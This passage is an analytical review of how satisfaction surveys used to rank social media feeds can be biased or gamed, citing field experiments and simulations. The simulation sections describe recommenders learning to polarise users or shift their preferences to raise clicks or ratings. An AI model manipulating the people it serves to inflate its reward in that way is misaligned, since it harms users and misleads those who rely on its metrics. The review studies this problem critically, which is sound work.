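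Kuaishou says it does this to reduce bias, by making sure that answers rest on a meaningful viewing experience. This makes some sense, since someone who swipes away after one second can hardly judge the whole video. But people often swipe away because they don't like what they see, and the survey leaves them out.

The table uses invented figures to show how this could mislead a ranker. They are based on the assumption that no satisfied user leaves before the trigger.

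| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| People who see the video | 100 | 100 |
| People who reach the trigger | 20 | 90 |
| Satisfied people among them | 18 | 70 |
| Survey score | 90% | 78% |
| Satisfied share of everyone who saw it | 18% | 70% |

A ranker trained only on the survey would rank video A higher, even though most people abandon it. It would learn to select videos that drive away the people who would have given them low ratings.

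Kuaishou's ranker is partly protected against this because it learns mainly from behaviour, which would show that people abandon A. The risk is greater among videos with similar predicted watch time. The bias can also lower the score. If a new ranker gets lukewarm viewers to stay for 8 seconds instead of 5, more of them see the survey question, and the score may fall even though they like the video no less than before.

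*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes three surveys that Meta ran on a personalised video feed in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. One asked whether a video was worth the user's time, another how well it matched their interests, and a third how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Each survey received between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers. The questions appeared at random positions in the feed, whether the person had watched, engaged with or skipped the video, with the stated aim of not systematically excluding skipped videos. The survey screen included a playable thumbnail so people could check which video the question was about.

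Meta's design is clearly better for measuring how users feel about everything the feed shows them. In the invented example, it would give A a score near 18% if people who skipped the video were as likely to answer as everyone else. Some answers do come from people who barely saw the video. Those answers may be poor judgements of its quality, but they are still evidence about whether it was a good recommendation.

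No published case appears to show a ranker exploiting a survey trigger. Kuaishou's trial can't show whether this happened, because satisfaction answers and watch time both improved. People may have liked the videos more, or the group who reached the survey question may have changed. Telling these apart would require the share of views that reached the trigger in each version of the feed, along with some answers collected at random.

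Li and colleagues checked that the answers matched behaviour. Satisfied people went on to engage with the video more than they usually did, and dissatisfied people less. This supports the answers Kuaishou collected, but it doesn't show how the people who left early would have answered.

The gap can also carry over into later research. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) uses the same questionnaire data as an approximate ground truth for testing another ranking method, so that test also omits any early leavers the questionnaire's trigger missed.

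### People who do not answer

Random asking removes the bias of the trigger but not that of non-response. Suppose the app in the first example asks at random, but people answer 2% of questions in good sessions and 1% in bad ones. Three quarters of the answers now come from good sessions, and the average is 3.80. Duan and colleagues give a general formula for the gap:

average among people who answer − true average = (1 − r) × (average among people who answer − average among people who do not)

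where r is the response rate. When r is near zero, almost the whole difference between the two groups ends up in the score.

Response rates on platforms are very low. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views, and people click on fewer than 2% of those questions, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. Response is also low when surveys follow a fixed schedule. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a research platform for news recommendation that sends readers short weekly surveys. Few readers fill them in, and the team is looking into whether it needs to offer incentives.

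LinkedIn's figures show how much a survey score can depend on who responds. The company asked members in its mobile app how likely they were to recommend the product, on a scale from 0 to 10. The *net promoter score* is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. In the United States, 0.96% of active job seekers responded, compared with 0.16% of other members, and the job seekers' score was 22.1 points higher. If the two groups were the same size, job seekers would give six of every seven answers, and the raw score would be almost 8 points too high.

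Duan and colleagues weighted the answers by job-seeking status and by how active members were. The score fell by 6.5 points in the United States and 10.9 in Germany, but only 0.6 in India. They had chosen the two characteristics that together changed the score most, which could exaggerate the correction. They were reassured that the same pair had the largest effect in nearly every country.

LinkedIn was comparing an old app with a new one, but a year after the launch about 5% of users had not switched. The company couldn't survey these users about an app they didn't use, and their activity and survey answers differed from those of other users. To weight the responses, the company had to assume that these users would have felt the same as similar members who had switched. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much bias remained.

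At TikTok, weighting survey answers changed the measured benefit of a new ranking model. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, trained a model to predict who would submit a survey, and the number of surveys a person had answered before was one of the most important predictors. They then gave more weight to answers from people who seldom reply. In a live trial, the share of answers that flagged sexual content fell by 1.44% without weighting and by 3.9% with it. The weighted figure may well be closer to the truth, but it assumes that reluctant users who did answer resemble those who didn't.

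Meta also weighted the answers by age, region, time on the platform and level of activity, after which respondents closely matched the target group on all four. This weighting corrects for mood only to the extent that mood correlates with those characteristics. If happier people answer more often among people with the same characteristics, the weighted score is still too high.

Platforms rarely learn how the majority who don't respond would have answered. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) estimated this for a customer chat service, using its logs to predict ratings for conversations that customers had not rated. Most of these customers were probably dissatisfied, unlike those who gave ratings. This result comes from a model's predictions rather than real answers, but it is consistent with the mood study in Leuven.

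The bias can also work against the product. Duan and colleagues warn that after a major redesign, people who dislike the change are more likely to respond. A score could then drop after the launch and recover as those people lost interest, even if users' overall opinion stayed the same.

Experience-sampling researchers have studied this problem for longer than platforms have. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* gives the example of someone in the middle of a marital argument, who is unlikely to stop and rate their mood. In *Never miss a beep*, Reiter and Schoedel (2023) tested more than 400 possible predictors on over 25,000 observations from 592 people. They could predict who would answer a given prompt, which means that missed prompts are not random.

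The patterns may differ between groups, though. *Uncovering the Missing Pieces*, a study of young people's media use, reviews earlier work in which high school students ignored more prompts at weekends, university students ignored more in midweek, and other studies found no effect. A platform would have to estimate its own patterns and check them again whenever its users changed.

### Earlier questions, endings and moods

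The questions that come just before a survey question can change the answers to it. The economist Angus Deaton found this in Gallup's daily survey of Americans, which asked people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10 (*The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans*, 2012). When Gallup asked political questions first, people gave lower ratings, and the difference was much larger than the fall in ratings during the worst of the financial crisis. For part of the period, Gallup asked only a random half of its sample the political questions, so differences between the people can't explain the gap.

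On a feed, people see posts before they see the survey question. A run of political news would plausibly lower their ratings of their lives in the same way, and removing the news would plausibly raise them. Deaton's result doesn't establish this, because reading a post is different from being asked to judge the state of the country.

People also judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end, a tendency psychologists call the *peak-end* effect. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

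A feed could raise its ratings for whole sessions by placing one excellent video just before the survey and leaving the rest unchanged, because people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end. The gain may be limited. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Balca Alaybek and colleagues confirmed that this peak-end effect is strong, but found that the average of all the moments predicted people's later judgements about as well.

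The evidence that passing moods change how people rate their whole lives is much weaker. In a 1983 study, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days. People reported higher life satisfaction on sunny days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer mentioned the weather first. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people use their current mood as a clue to how their life is going, unless something makes them aware of what caused the mood.

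The study had fewer than a hundred participants, and later tests have mostly failed to support it. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) compared the weather with the life satisfaction of over a million Americans and found no relationship or a very small one. Stevie Yap and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of mood on life satisfaction nine times and generally found a small effect or none.

A cheerful clip probably does little to change how someone rates their life as a whole. But answers to "How do you feel right now?" are meant to change with mood, so they depend heavily on when the platform asks.

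### Answers meant to steer the feed

Users may also change their answers once they know what the platform does with them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip the songs.

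Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the software would rely more on likes and dislikes, and others that it would rely more on how long they listened. A third group got no such information. In fact, the player chose every song at random, so differences in the recommendations could not explain differences in behaviour.

People who were told that likes mattered gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 6.4 among people told that listening time mattered. People told neither fell in between. In a separate comparison, people who expected personal recommendations at the end gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who thought the study was about the general public's taste. They also skipped more songs within the first five seconds, apparently giving up some listening to teach the software what they wanted.

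Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't be the main explanation, because people who expected recommendations also made more use of the player's other buttons, which the instructions never mentioned. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked because they didn't want too much of it later.

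The experiment measured likes and listening, not answers to satisfaction surveys, so it is indirect evidence about feeds ranked by those answers. But surveys let people tell the platform what they want even more directly. Someone might enjoy a celebrity video but tap "not worth my time" to avoid seeing ten more, or be bored by a friend's post but tap "yes" to keep seeing that friend, so the average score could move in either direction. If a platform announced that survey answers now shaped the feed, a later change in the score might reflect what people wanted to see next more than how they felt about what they had just seen.

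## Simulations: rankers that learn to change the user

Users' answers sometimes change because they are trying to steer a feed, but they can also change because the feed has changed what they want. If seeing a lot of something makes people like it more, a ranker can raise its score by moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. This is a *preference shift*, a change that recommendations cause in what a user wants or reports. Such a shift may be welcome, as when a feed introduces someone to jazz. It becomes proxy gaming when the change in the person's wants raises the score without making them better off.

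The clearest demonstrations that a ranker can learn to do this come from simulations, where researchers write the rules for how users respond.

### Why it matters how far ahead a ranker looks

Suppose a feed earns one point whenever a user says a video was worth their time. At first, the user says so for 60% of cooking videos and 50% of gossip videos. Each gossip video they watch raises the gossip rate by 10 percentage points, up to 90%. Cooking videos don't change either rate.

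A ranker that scores each video by its immediate result always picks cooking, and ten videos earn it 6 points on average. Ten gossip videos would earn 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 points, then 0.9 six times, for a total of 8. To discover this, a ranker has to give the first gossip video credit for what happens later. *Reinforcement learning* does this. The software tries different actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over a whole sequence:

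total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second and so on, and the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0.5, ten cooking videos still have a higher discounted total than ten gossip videos, 1.20 compared with 1.19. At γ = 0.9, the gossip videos have the higher total, 4.96 compared with 3.91.

Researchers call a ranker *myopic* if γ is zero. A myopic ranker gets no credit for later answers, so its training doesn't directly reward it for changing the user, but it can still do so by accident. If the user had approved of 65% of gossip videos at the start, the myopic ranker would have shown gossip from the beginning, and the user's approval would have risen to the same 90%.

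### Polarising users to get more clicks

A simulated recommender in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) learned to make users more partisan so that they would click more later. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*. By their definition, a recommender exploits tampering if the same training would have led it to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' preferences.

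The recommender showed each user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point per click. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever a partisan user saw a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's posts rose by a random factor, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on studies that found exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

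They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each choice will eventually bring in each situation. They set the discount factor γ to 0.999, so the last click counted almost as much as the first. The recommender showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the posts, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed them left-wing posts. Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whom opposing posts did not affect, mostly got posts that matched their initial preferences.

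Kasirzadeh and Evans do not give the average size of the polarising factor, but even a small one would increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing posts at 40% get 12 clicks from the strong left user. If the first eight posts are right-wing instead, those eight get only 0.8 clicks. But if each one multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.08, the 22 left-wing posts that follow get about 16, for a total of about 17.

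The simulation assumed the polarising effect, and the recommender learned to use it, including on four users it had not been trained on. However, a crude alternative that showed random posts for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced tampering when it was hardly necessary. The result could also mean that a platform would lose little by avoiding tampering. The comparison isn't entirely clean, though, since the random posts would have polarised users a little too.

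Engagement and users' interests do not always conflict in such models. In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) simulated a network of people who either cooperate with their contacts or exploit them, and who ask for new contacts only when exploited. Recommenders that maximised the number of changed contacts generally left this society worse off than ones that maximised cooperation, but there were exceptions.

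Both simulations rewarded the ranker for users' behaviour, not their reported satisfaction. Tampering would work the same way on survey answers if exposure changed those answers as it changed clicks, but neither simulation tested this.

### Users who adopt convenient tastes

People may also drift towards tastes that a feed can easily satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, took this idea from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. At each step, their simulated users weigh their current tastes against others that they expect the feed to satisfy better.

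The model represents tastes as directions on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. Users with tastes in two other regions choose less randomly, which lets a ranker get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues trained a myopic ranker and a long-horizon one with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, then used three standards to judge the items users chose.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Myopic ranker | Long-horizon ranker |
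|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's preferences at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon ranker raised engagement by 31%, but before their tastes changed, the same users would have given these items a total value slightly below zero. The myopic ranker shifted users' tastes in the same direction, though less strongly.

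In this model, engagement is how much users value an item according to their current tastes. Honest answers to a satisfaction survey would therefore also have favoured the long-horizon ranker, even with perfect sampling and no bias in who responded.

Whether these users are worse off depends on which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues don't claim that the original preferences are always right, since people's tastes change anyway. They use random recommendations as a rough stand-in for how tastes would develop without a ranker, though a random feed also influences users. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences, has to choose a similar baseline.

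A real platform can't observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past recommendations and choices. The model's estimates correctly ranked the long-horizon feed below one trained with a penalty for shifting users' preferences. But they underestimated the damage, putting the long-horizon feed's score under users' initial preferences at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08.

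Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learning ranker would act on its incentive to shift preferences. The experiment shows what such a ranker can do when convenient tastes exist and users move towards them, but not that real users have such tastes.

### Selection can reward what the ranker ignores

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how the process around a ranker can lead even a myopic one to learn to change its users. The paper calls an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise a system's score, and *revealed* if the system would learn that behaviour with enough training. For a myopic ranker, the incentive to shift users may be present but hidden.

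The first test was a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. If it defects, it gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. A program trained only on immediate reward should defect every time, and ordinary programs almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Programs that happened to cooperate for several rounds collected the delayed benefits, scored well and were copied. With large populations, cooperation often became dominant, even though each program was still trained only on immediate reward.

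An outer loop isn't always necessary. In some runs, myopic Q-learning failed to separate the effect of its current choice from that of its previous one, because the two choices were usually the same. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only with a specially chosen starting point.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each time the recommender put a type of article at the top for a type of user, those users became more interested in it. Users also came back more often if they liked what they saw. The recommender's score was its accuracy in predicting clicks, which it could raise by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable.

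In 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, the outer loop improved accuracy but also changed users' interests faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the outer loop increased these changes only for those that were right more than 60% of the time, and reduced them for weaker ones.

After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. This suggests that an average survey score could also rise because hard-to-please users leave, even if the remaining users feel the same as before.

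Krueger and colleagues built the changes in interest and loyalty into their simulation, which they call "an extremely crude representation of reality". The experiment gives evidence about the effect of the outer loop, which increased changes that would have happened anyway.

Platforms have something like an outer loop in their launch tests, where engineers keep the versions of the feed that score best. A version that makes its users easier to satisfy during the test has an advantage, even if its ranker is myopic. The resemblance is loose, because the simulated loop selected recommenders every ten steps, while a platform compares far fewer versions and usually runs each test for only a week or two. A change in users that takes longer than the test won't affect the launch decision, but it could affect a longer comparison with a holdout.

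### A user whose answers drift

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang comes closest to a feed guided by what users report. Each item is a single number, which might represent how much news it contains. The user has an intrinsic preference θ, set at 0.2, but what they say they want also depends on what the feed has already shown them. After t items, x₁ to x_t, their declared preference is

θ_t = (αθ + x₁ + … + x_t) / (α + t)

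The number α sets how firmly the user holds to the intrinsic preference. With α = 5, the intrinsic preference carries as much weight as five recommendations, so half of the declared preference comes from the feed after five items and 95% after 95 items.

After each item, the user says whether they would like the number to be higher or lower, and the recommender moves that way:

x_{t+1} = x_t + ω/t if the answer is "higher", and x_t − ω/t if it is "lower"

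The steps shrink over time, and ω sets how large they are. With α = 5, ω = 0.19 and a first item of 0, the rule gives these first five rounds:

| Round | Item shown | Declared preference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.167 | Higher |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.170 | Lower |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.161 | Higher |
| 4 | 0.158 | 0.160 | Higher |
| 5 | 0.206 | 0.165 | Lower |

By round 25, the user's declared preference is about 0.16, and the recommended items stay close to it. The recommender started too low and lowered the user's declared preference. The user answers sincerely throughout, and the recommender follows those answers.

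El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 random values of ω over 100 rounds, scoring each with two models of the user. The model used for the platform's test has α wrongly set to 50, which underestimates how much the feed influences people. The model representing reality has α = 5. The two scores had a correlation of 0.8, which would normally make the test look trustworthy. The value that did best in the test, ω = 0.19, scored 61,099 there but only 986 in reality. The best available value, 0.31, would have scored 56,539 in reality.

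Much of this gap comes from the scoring formula, which gives almost no credit for near misses. An item that matches the preference exactly scores 100,000, while one that misses by 0.04 scores about 600.

The paper is also inconsistent about which preference the score uses. Its formula measures each item's distance from the declared preference, but its text refers to the intrinsic one. The published figures appear to follow the text. With ω = 0.19, the average score per round is about 1,000 measured against the intrinsic preference and tens of thousands against the declared one. If a survey had asked these users whether the feed suited them, they would therefore have said they were very satisfied.

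The harm from this recommender comes from choosing ω with a test that underestimates the feed's influence. The recommender does not plan ahead or learn how to change the user. The drift is an assumption, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example is not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. But the example does show that a feed guided by sincere answers can lead people away from what they originally wanted without long-horizon training.

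### How far ahead production systems look

One objection to these simulations is that most production rankers do not plan over long horizons. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described rankers as traditionally myopic, but called optimisation for long-term engagement "a growing trend". Companies have since published tests of longer-horizon systems on tens of millions of people.

*RecoMind* (2025) compared a reinforcement learning ranker with a one-step ranker on a video platform, in a trial with 40 million users. The reinforcement learning ranker increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. The paper describes these gains as greater satisfaction, but they are measures of behaviour. The ranker optimised only for rewards within a single session, so it was not rewarded for any effect that changes in users' tastes had on later days.

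*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that Kuaishou trained on the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. Late in 2024 the company ran it for 20% of users of its short-video feed. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, which the paper describes as highly significant at Kuaishou's scale. In an earlier trial on a live-streaming feed, the company optimized the system for revenue.

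A ranker can also have a long-term target without planning a sequence of recommendations. Pinterest trained a model to factor in whether people would return to saved posts within seven days. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month trial with about 12 million users in each group, in which clicks on revisited posts rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), also from Pinterest, describes a way to credit recommendations for later engagement. A test on 1.5% of home-feed traffic for three to four weeks found gains in the company's measure of successful sessions, which correlates with how regularly people use the service.

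So the reply is weaker than it was in 2022, because some large platforms now reward rankers for what users do later. Such rewards can favour a preference shift if it makes people watch more or come back. But these trials do not show that any shift took place. People might have watched more because the ranker served their existing tastes better. Telling the two apart would require evidence of what people wanted before and after, but the reported gains are in watching, clicking, saving and returning.

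The rewards also differ from the one at issue here. Training a ranker on return visits rewards it for changing whatever keeps people away, which may or may not be dissatisfaction, whereas training it on months of predicted survey answers would reward it more directly for changing the answers.

### Do users follow so easily?

In the older simulations, users mostly change in whatever direction the feed pushes them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their own preferences. Under certain conditions, the recommendations eventually stop directly affecting these users' opinions. Real users probably fall between these two models. None of the four main simulations includes users who deliberately steer the recommender, as people did in the music experiment by Cen and colleagues.

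Researchers have also started to replace hand-written rules with language models that simulate users. *SimUSER* (2025) showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films, and asked them to rate 500 randomly chosen films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of scrolling. Their ratings of action and horror rose, particularly after more than 20 pages, while their ratings of very different genres tended to fall. Because this is a shift in reported preferences, it is more relevant to surveys than a change in clicks would be.

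However, the language model may simply be reproducing what it has read, since psychologists have long written about people coming to like what they see often. The *SimUSER* paper asks for more validation with other datasets. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), another simulation study of recommender systems, notes that modelling choices critically shape the results. Experiments on people are needed to find out whether a pleasant feed changes what they report, and by how much.

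## Experiments on people: content that lifts reported mood and what it leaves out

A ranker rewarded for users' reported mood might fill the feed with pleasant, low-information posts. This would be gaming only if such posts raised reported mood and showing more of them deprived people of something their mood reports don't capture. The experiments below are relevant to each condition, but none trained a ranker on reported mood and then measured what knowledge its users lost.

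### Fewer sad posts, slightly happier words

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the emotional mix of some users' feeds to see whether their own posts would change. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. The experiment covered 689,003 people. Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Comparison groups lost a similar number of posts at random.

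When Facebook hid negative posts, the share of positive words in what people wrote rose by 0.06 percentage points, or about one extra positive word in every 1,700. The share of negative words fell by 0.07 points. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations.

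Nobody asked these users how they felt, so the direction of the effect fits the claim that a more cheerful feed raises reported mood but doesn't establish it. Someone who sees friends complaining may hold back a joke out of tact, without feeling any worse. *Digital emotional regulation paradox*, a survey study of psychological resilience, cites the experiment as highlighting "the powerful influence of curated content on user emotional states", but a count of words can't support a claim that strong.

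Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, studied the effects of rain instead of changing anyone's feed. They found that rain altered the emotional content of Facebook users' status messages and also affected the messages of their friends in other cities where it was dry. This makes it more believable that emotional expression spreads through a feed, but it too is evidence about what people write rather than how they feel.

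Neither study measured what people missed. A post with a negative word may be a complaint about traffic or news that a friend is in hospital, and Facebook's software treated both the same way.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, came closer to a feed ranked by survey answers. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read all of these tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

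The tweets that Twitter selected made people 0.12 standard deviations happier than the most recent tweets did. They also made people 0.27 standard deviations angrier, and somewhat sadder and more anxious. A platform that asked users only about happiness would have counted this ranking as an improvement.

People said they wanted the tweets Twitter selected only slightly more than those in the chronological list, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they rated Twitter's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological list.

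In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by whether that person wanted more like them. A tweet scored 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. The ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random, made readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious than Twitter's selection had.

Ranking by stated preference therefore raised reported mood, although mood was not the target. But people gave both ratings for each tweet at the same time, so a tweet that amused them would tend to score well on both. A real ranker would also have to predict these ratings, and because such predictions are often inaccurate, the gain would probably be much smaller.

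The re-ranked feed contained fewer partisan and hostile tweets. Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets from the other political side. The fall in hostility came mainly from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A user who saw only the survey results would learn that the feed had become more pleasant but might not notice that it had also become more one-sided.

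This finding may not carry over to larger feeds. Each person's pool held only about twenty tweets, and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement. Milli and colleagues suggest that people might welcome civil posts from the other side if the pool contained more of them. They also contrast their result with a Facebook study by Amanda Agan and colleagues (2023), in which ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people of the user's own race or religion.

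Many tweets had the same score, and the one-sidedness came partly from how the researchers broke ties. When they used hostility towards the other side as the tiebreaker, hostile content fell a great deal without any increase in posts from the reader's own side.

The study did not test what people learned, so it is unclear whether these users lost information. Some tweets from the other side may make arguments they have never heard, while others may just repeat insults they already know.

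### Leaving Facebook: better mood, less news

The best evidence that mood and knowledge can move in opposite directions comes from an experiment that paid people to stop using Facebook. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 users before the 2018 midterm elections in the United States. Their main comparison covers the 1,661 who were willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for $102 or less. A random group of them was paid to do so, and over 90% of that group complied.

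An index of wellbeing, which included happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression, improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the range to about the 54th percentile. Scores on a quiz about recent news fell by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle to about the 42nd percentile. People also reported spending about 15% less time on news, so they did not fully replace the news they had been getting from Facebook.

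A wellbeing survey would have recorded the gain but not the loss of knowledge. The timing of the questions also mattered. When the researchers asked about mood in short daily text messages, the effect was positive but not statistically significant.

Deactivating Facebook takes away far more than news. Participants also lost holiday photographs, arguments and messages from friends, and they gained about an hour a day, some of which they spent with family and friends. Any of these changes could explain the better mood. Participants also knew they had left Facebook, and some may have felt they should report a benefit.

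Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. One group deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the comparison group deactivated theirs for only the first week. In a 2025 working paper on users' emotional state, they report that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who deactivated Facebook and 0.041 for those who deactivated Instagram.

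The effect on knowledge was less clear this time. In a 2024 article on the same experiments, the researchers found that leaving Facebook had no significant effect on their overall knowledge index. Secondary analyses suggested that people who left knew less general news but may also have believed less online misinformation. These two effects could have cancelled out in the overall index.

Together these trials make the second part of the claim plausible, since people can feel somewhat better while knowing less. They do not show that a feed with less news would have the same effect.

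### Putting news into the feed

Other researchers have done the opposite and added news. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,395 Instagram or WhatsApp users in France and Germany. The researchers asked each person to follow two accounts for two weeks with notifications switched on. Some people were given news organisations to follow, and the others were given accounts about cooking, cinema or art.

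This experiment is close to the comparison that matters for low-information content, because it compared news with something pleasant rather than with nothing. People who followed the news accounts knew more about current affairs, were better at telling true stories from false ones, and trusted the news more. UC Davis' *Mainstream News in Your Feed Sharpens Fact-Checking Skills* adds that they spent no less time on the platforms.

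Altay and colleagues found no significant effect on how informed people felt, so participants had learned something but did not notice, or at least did not report it. A platform that ranked posts by answers to "Do you feel informed?" would have had no reason to favour the news accounts. This is the most direct evidence that a self-report can miss a gain in knowledge, and presumably a loss as well. The abstract gives no result for mood or wellbeing, so it does not show whether learning more made people feel worse.

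*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured both wellbeing and knowledge while changing live feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The trial included 9,386 Americans and lasted about six months around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned participants to keep their ordinary feeds or to see one of five alternatives, delivered through a browser extension. Most of the alternatives were designed to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans.

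One of the alternatives, *Add News*, inserted posts from 95 reputable news organisations on topics the person already saw, up to a limit of 15% of the feed. The researchers measured wellbeing with five statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". They measured news knowledge by asking people which of five recent headlines were true. They also asked people about their experience of each platform, including whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly.

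The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with ordinary feeds. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Change to the feed | Experience of the platforms | Wellbeing | News knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| News added | −0.068* | −0.016 | −0.089 |
| Political posts swapped for ones that challenge stereotypes | −0.064* | 0.013 | −0.019 |
| Political posts swapped for ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.010 | −0.013 | −0.019 |
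| Constructive posts and comments moved up | −0.025 | −0.006 | 0.041 |
| Constructive ones moved up, hostile ones moved down | −0.016 | 0.003 | −0.028 |
| All five combined | −0.038* | −0.003 | −0.024 |

Adding news made people rate the platforms slightly worse. A company that launched only highly rated feeds would reject *Add News*, even though it reduced hostility between the parties by 0.044 standard deviations. This fits the idea that rewarding good ratings pushes news out of feeds.

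But the added news did not make people better informed. The estimated effect on knowledge is below zero, and its 95% confidence interval, about −0.22 to 0.04, is consistent with at most a small gain. On this evidence, users would have lost no measurable knowledge of the news if a company had rejected *Add News*.

The dose may have been too small. The extension worked only in a desktop browser, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Before the trial, half of the participants who used Facebook in that browser had it open for less than about three minutes a day. The news posts did not appear on Facebook until 21 October, barely a week before the second survey began. During a presidential campaign, people were also likely to hear about the biggest political stories regardless of what was in their feeds.

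The knowledge measure was also imprecise. Given the standard error that Stray and colleagues report, a trial of this size would reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more. That is almost as large as the loss of knowledge from giving up Facebook altogether in a 2018 experiment, and the researchers modelled their quiz on the one from that experiment. Dropout was also high, with only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension answering the final survey, but it did not differ noticeably between the groups.

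The feeds may affect some users differently from the average. Among people who did not identify with the Democrats or lean towards them, the five feeds combined lowered knowledge by about 0.15 standard deviations while wellbeing hardly changed, so a wellbeing survey would not have detected the loss. This result could be due to chance, because the researchers split the sample by party, race and gender and looked at eight outcomes for each.

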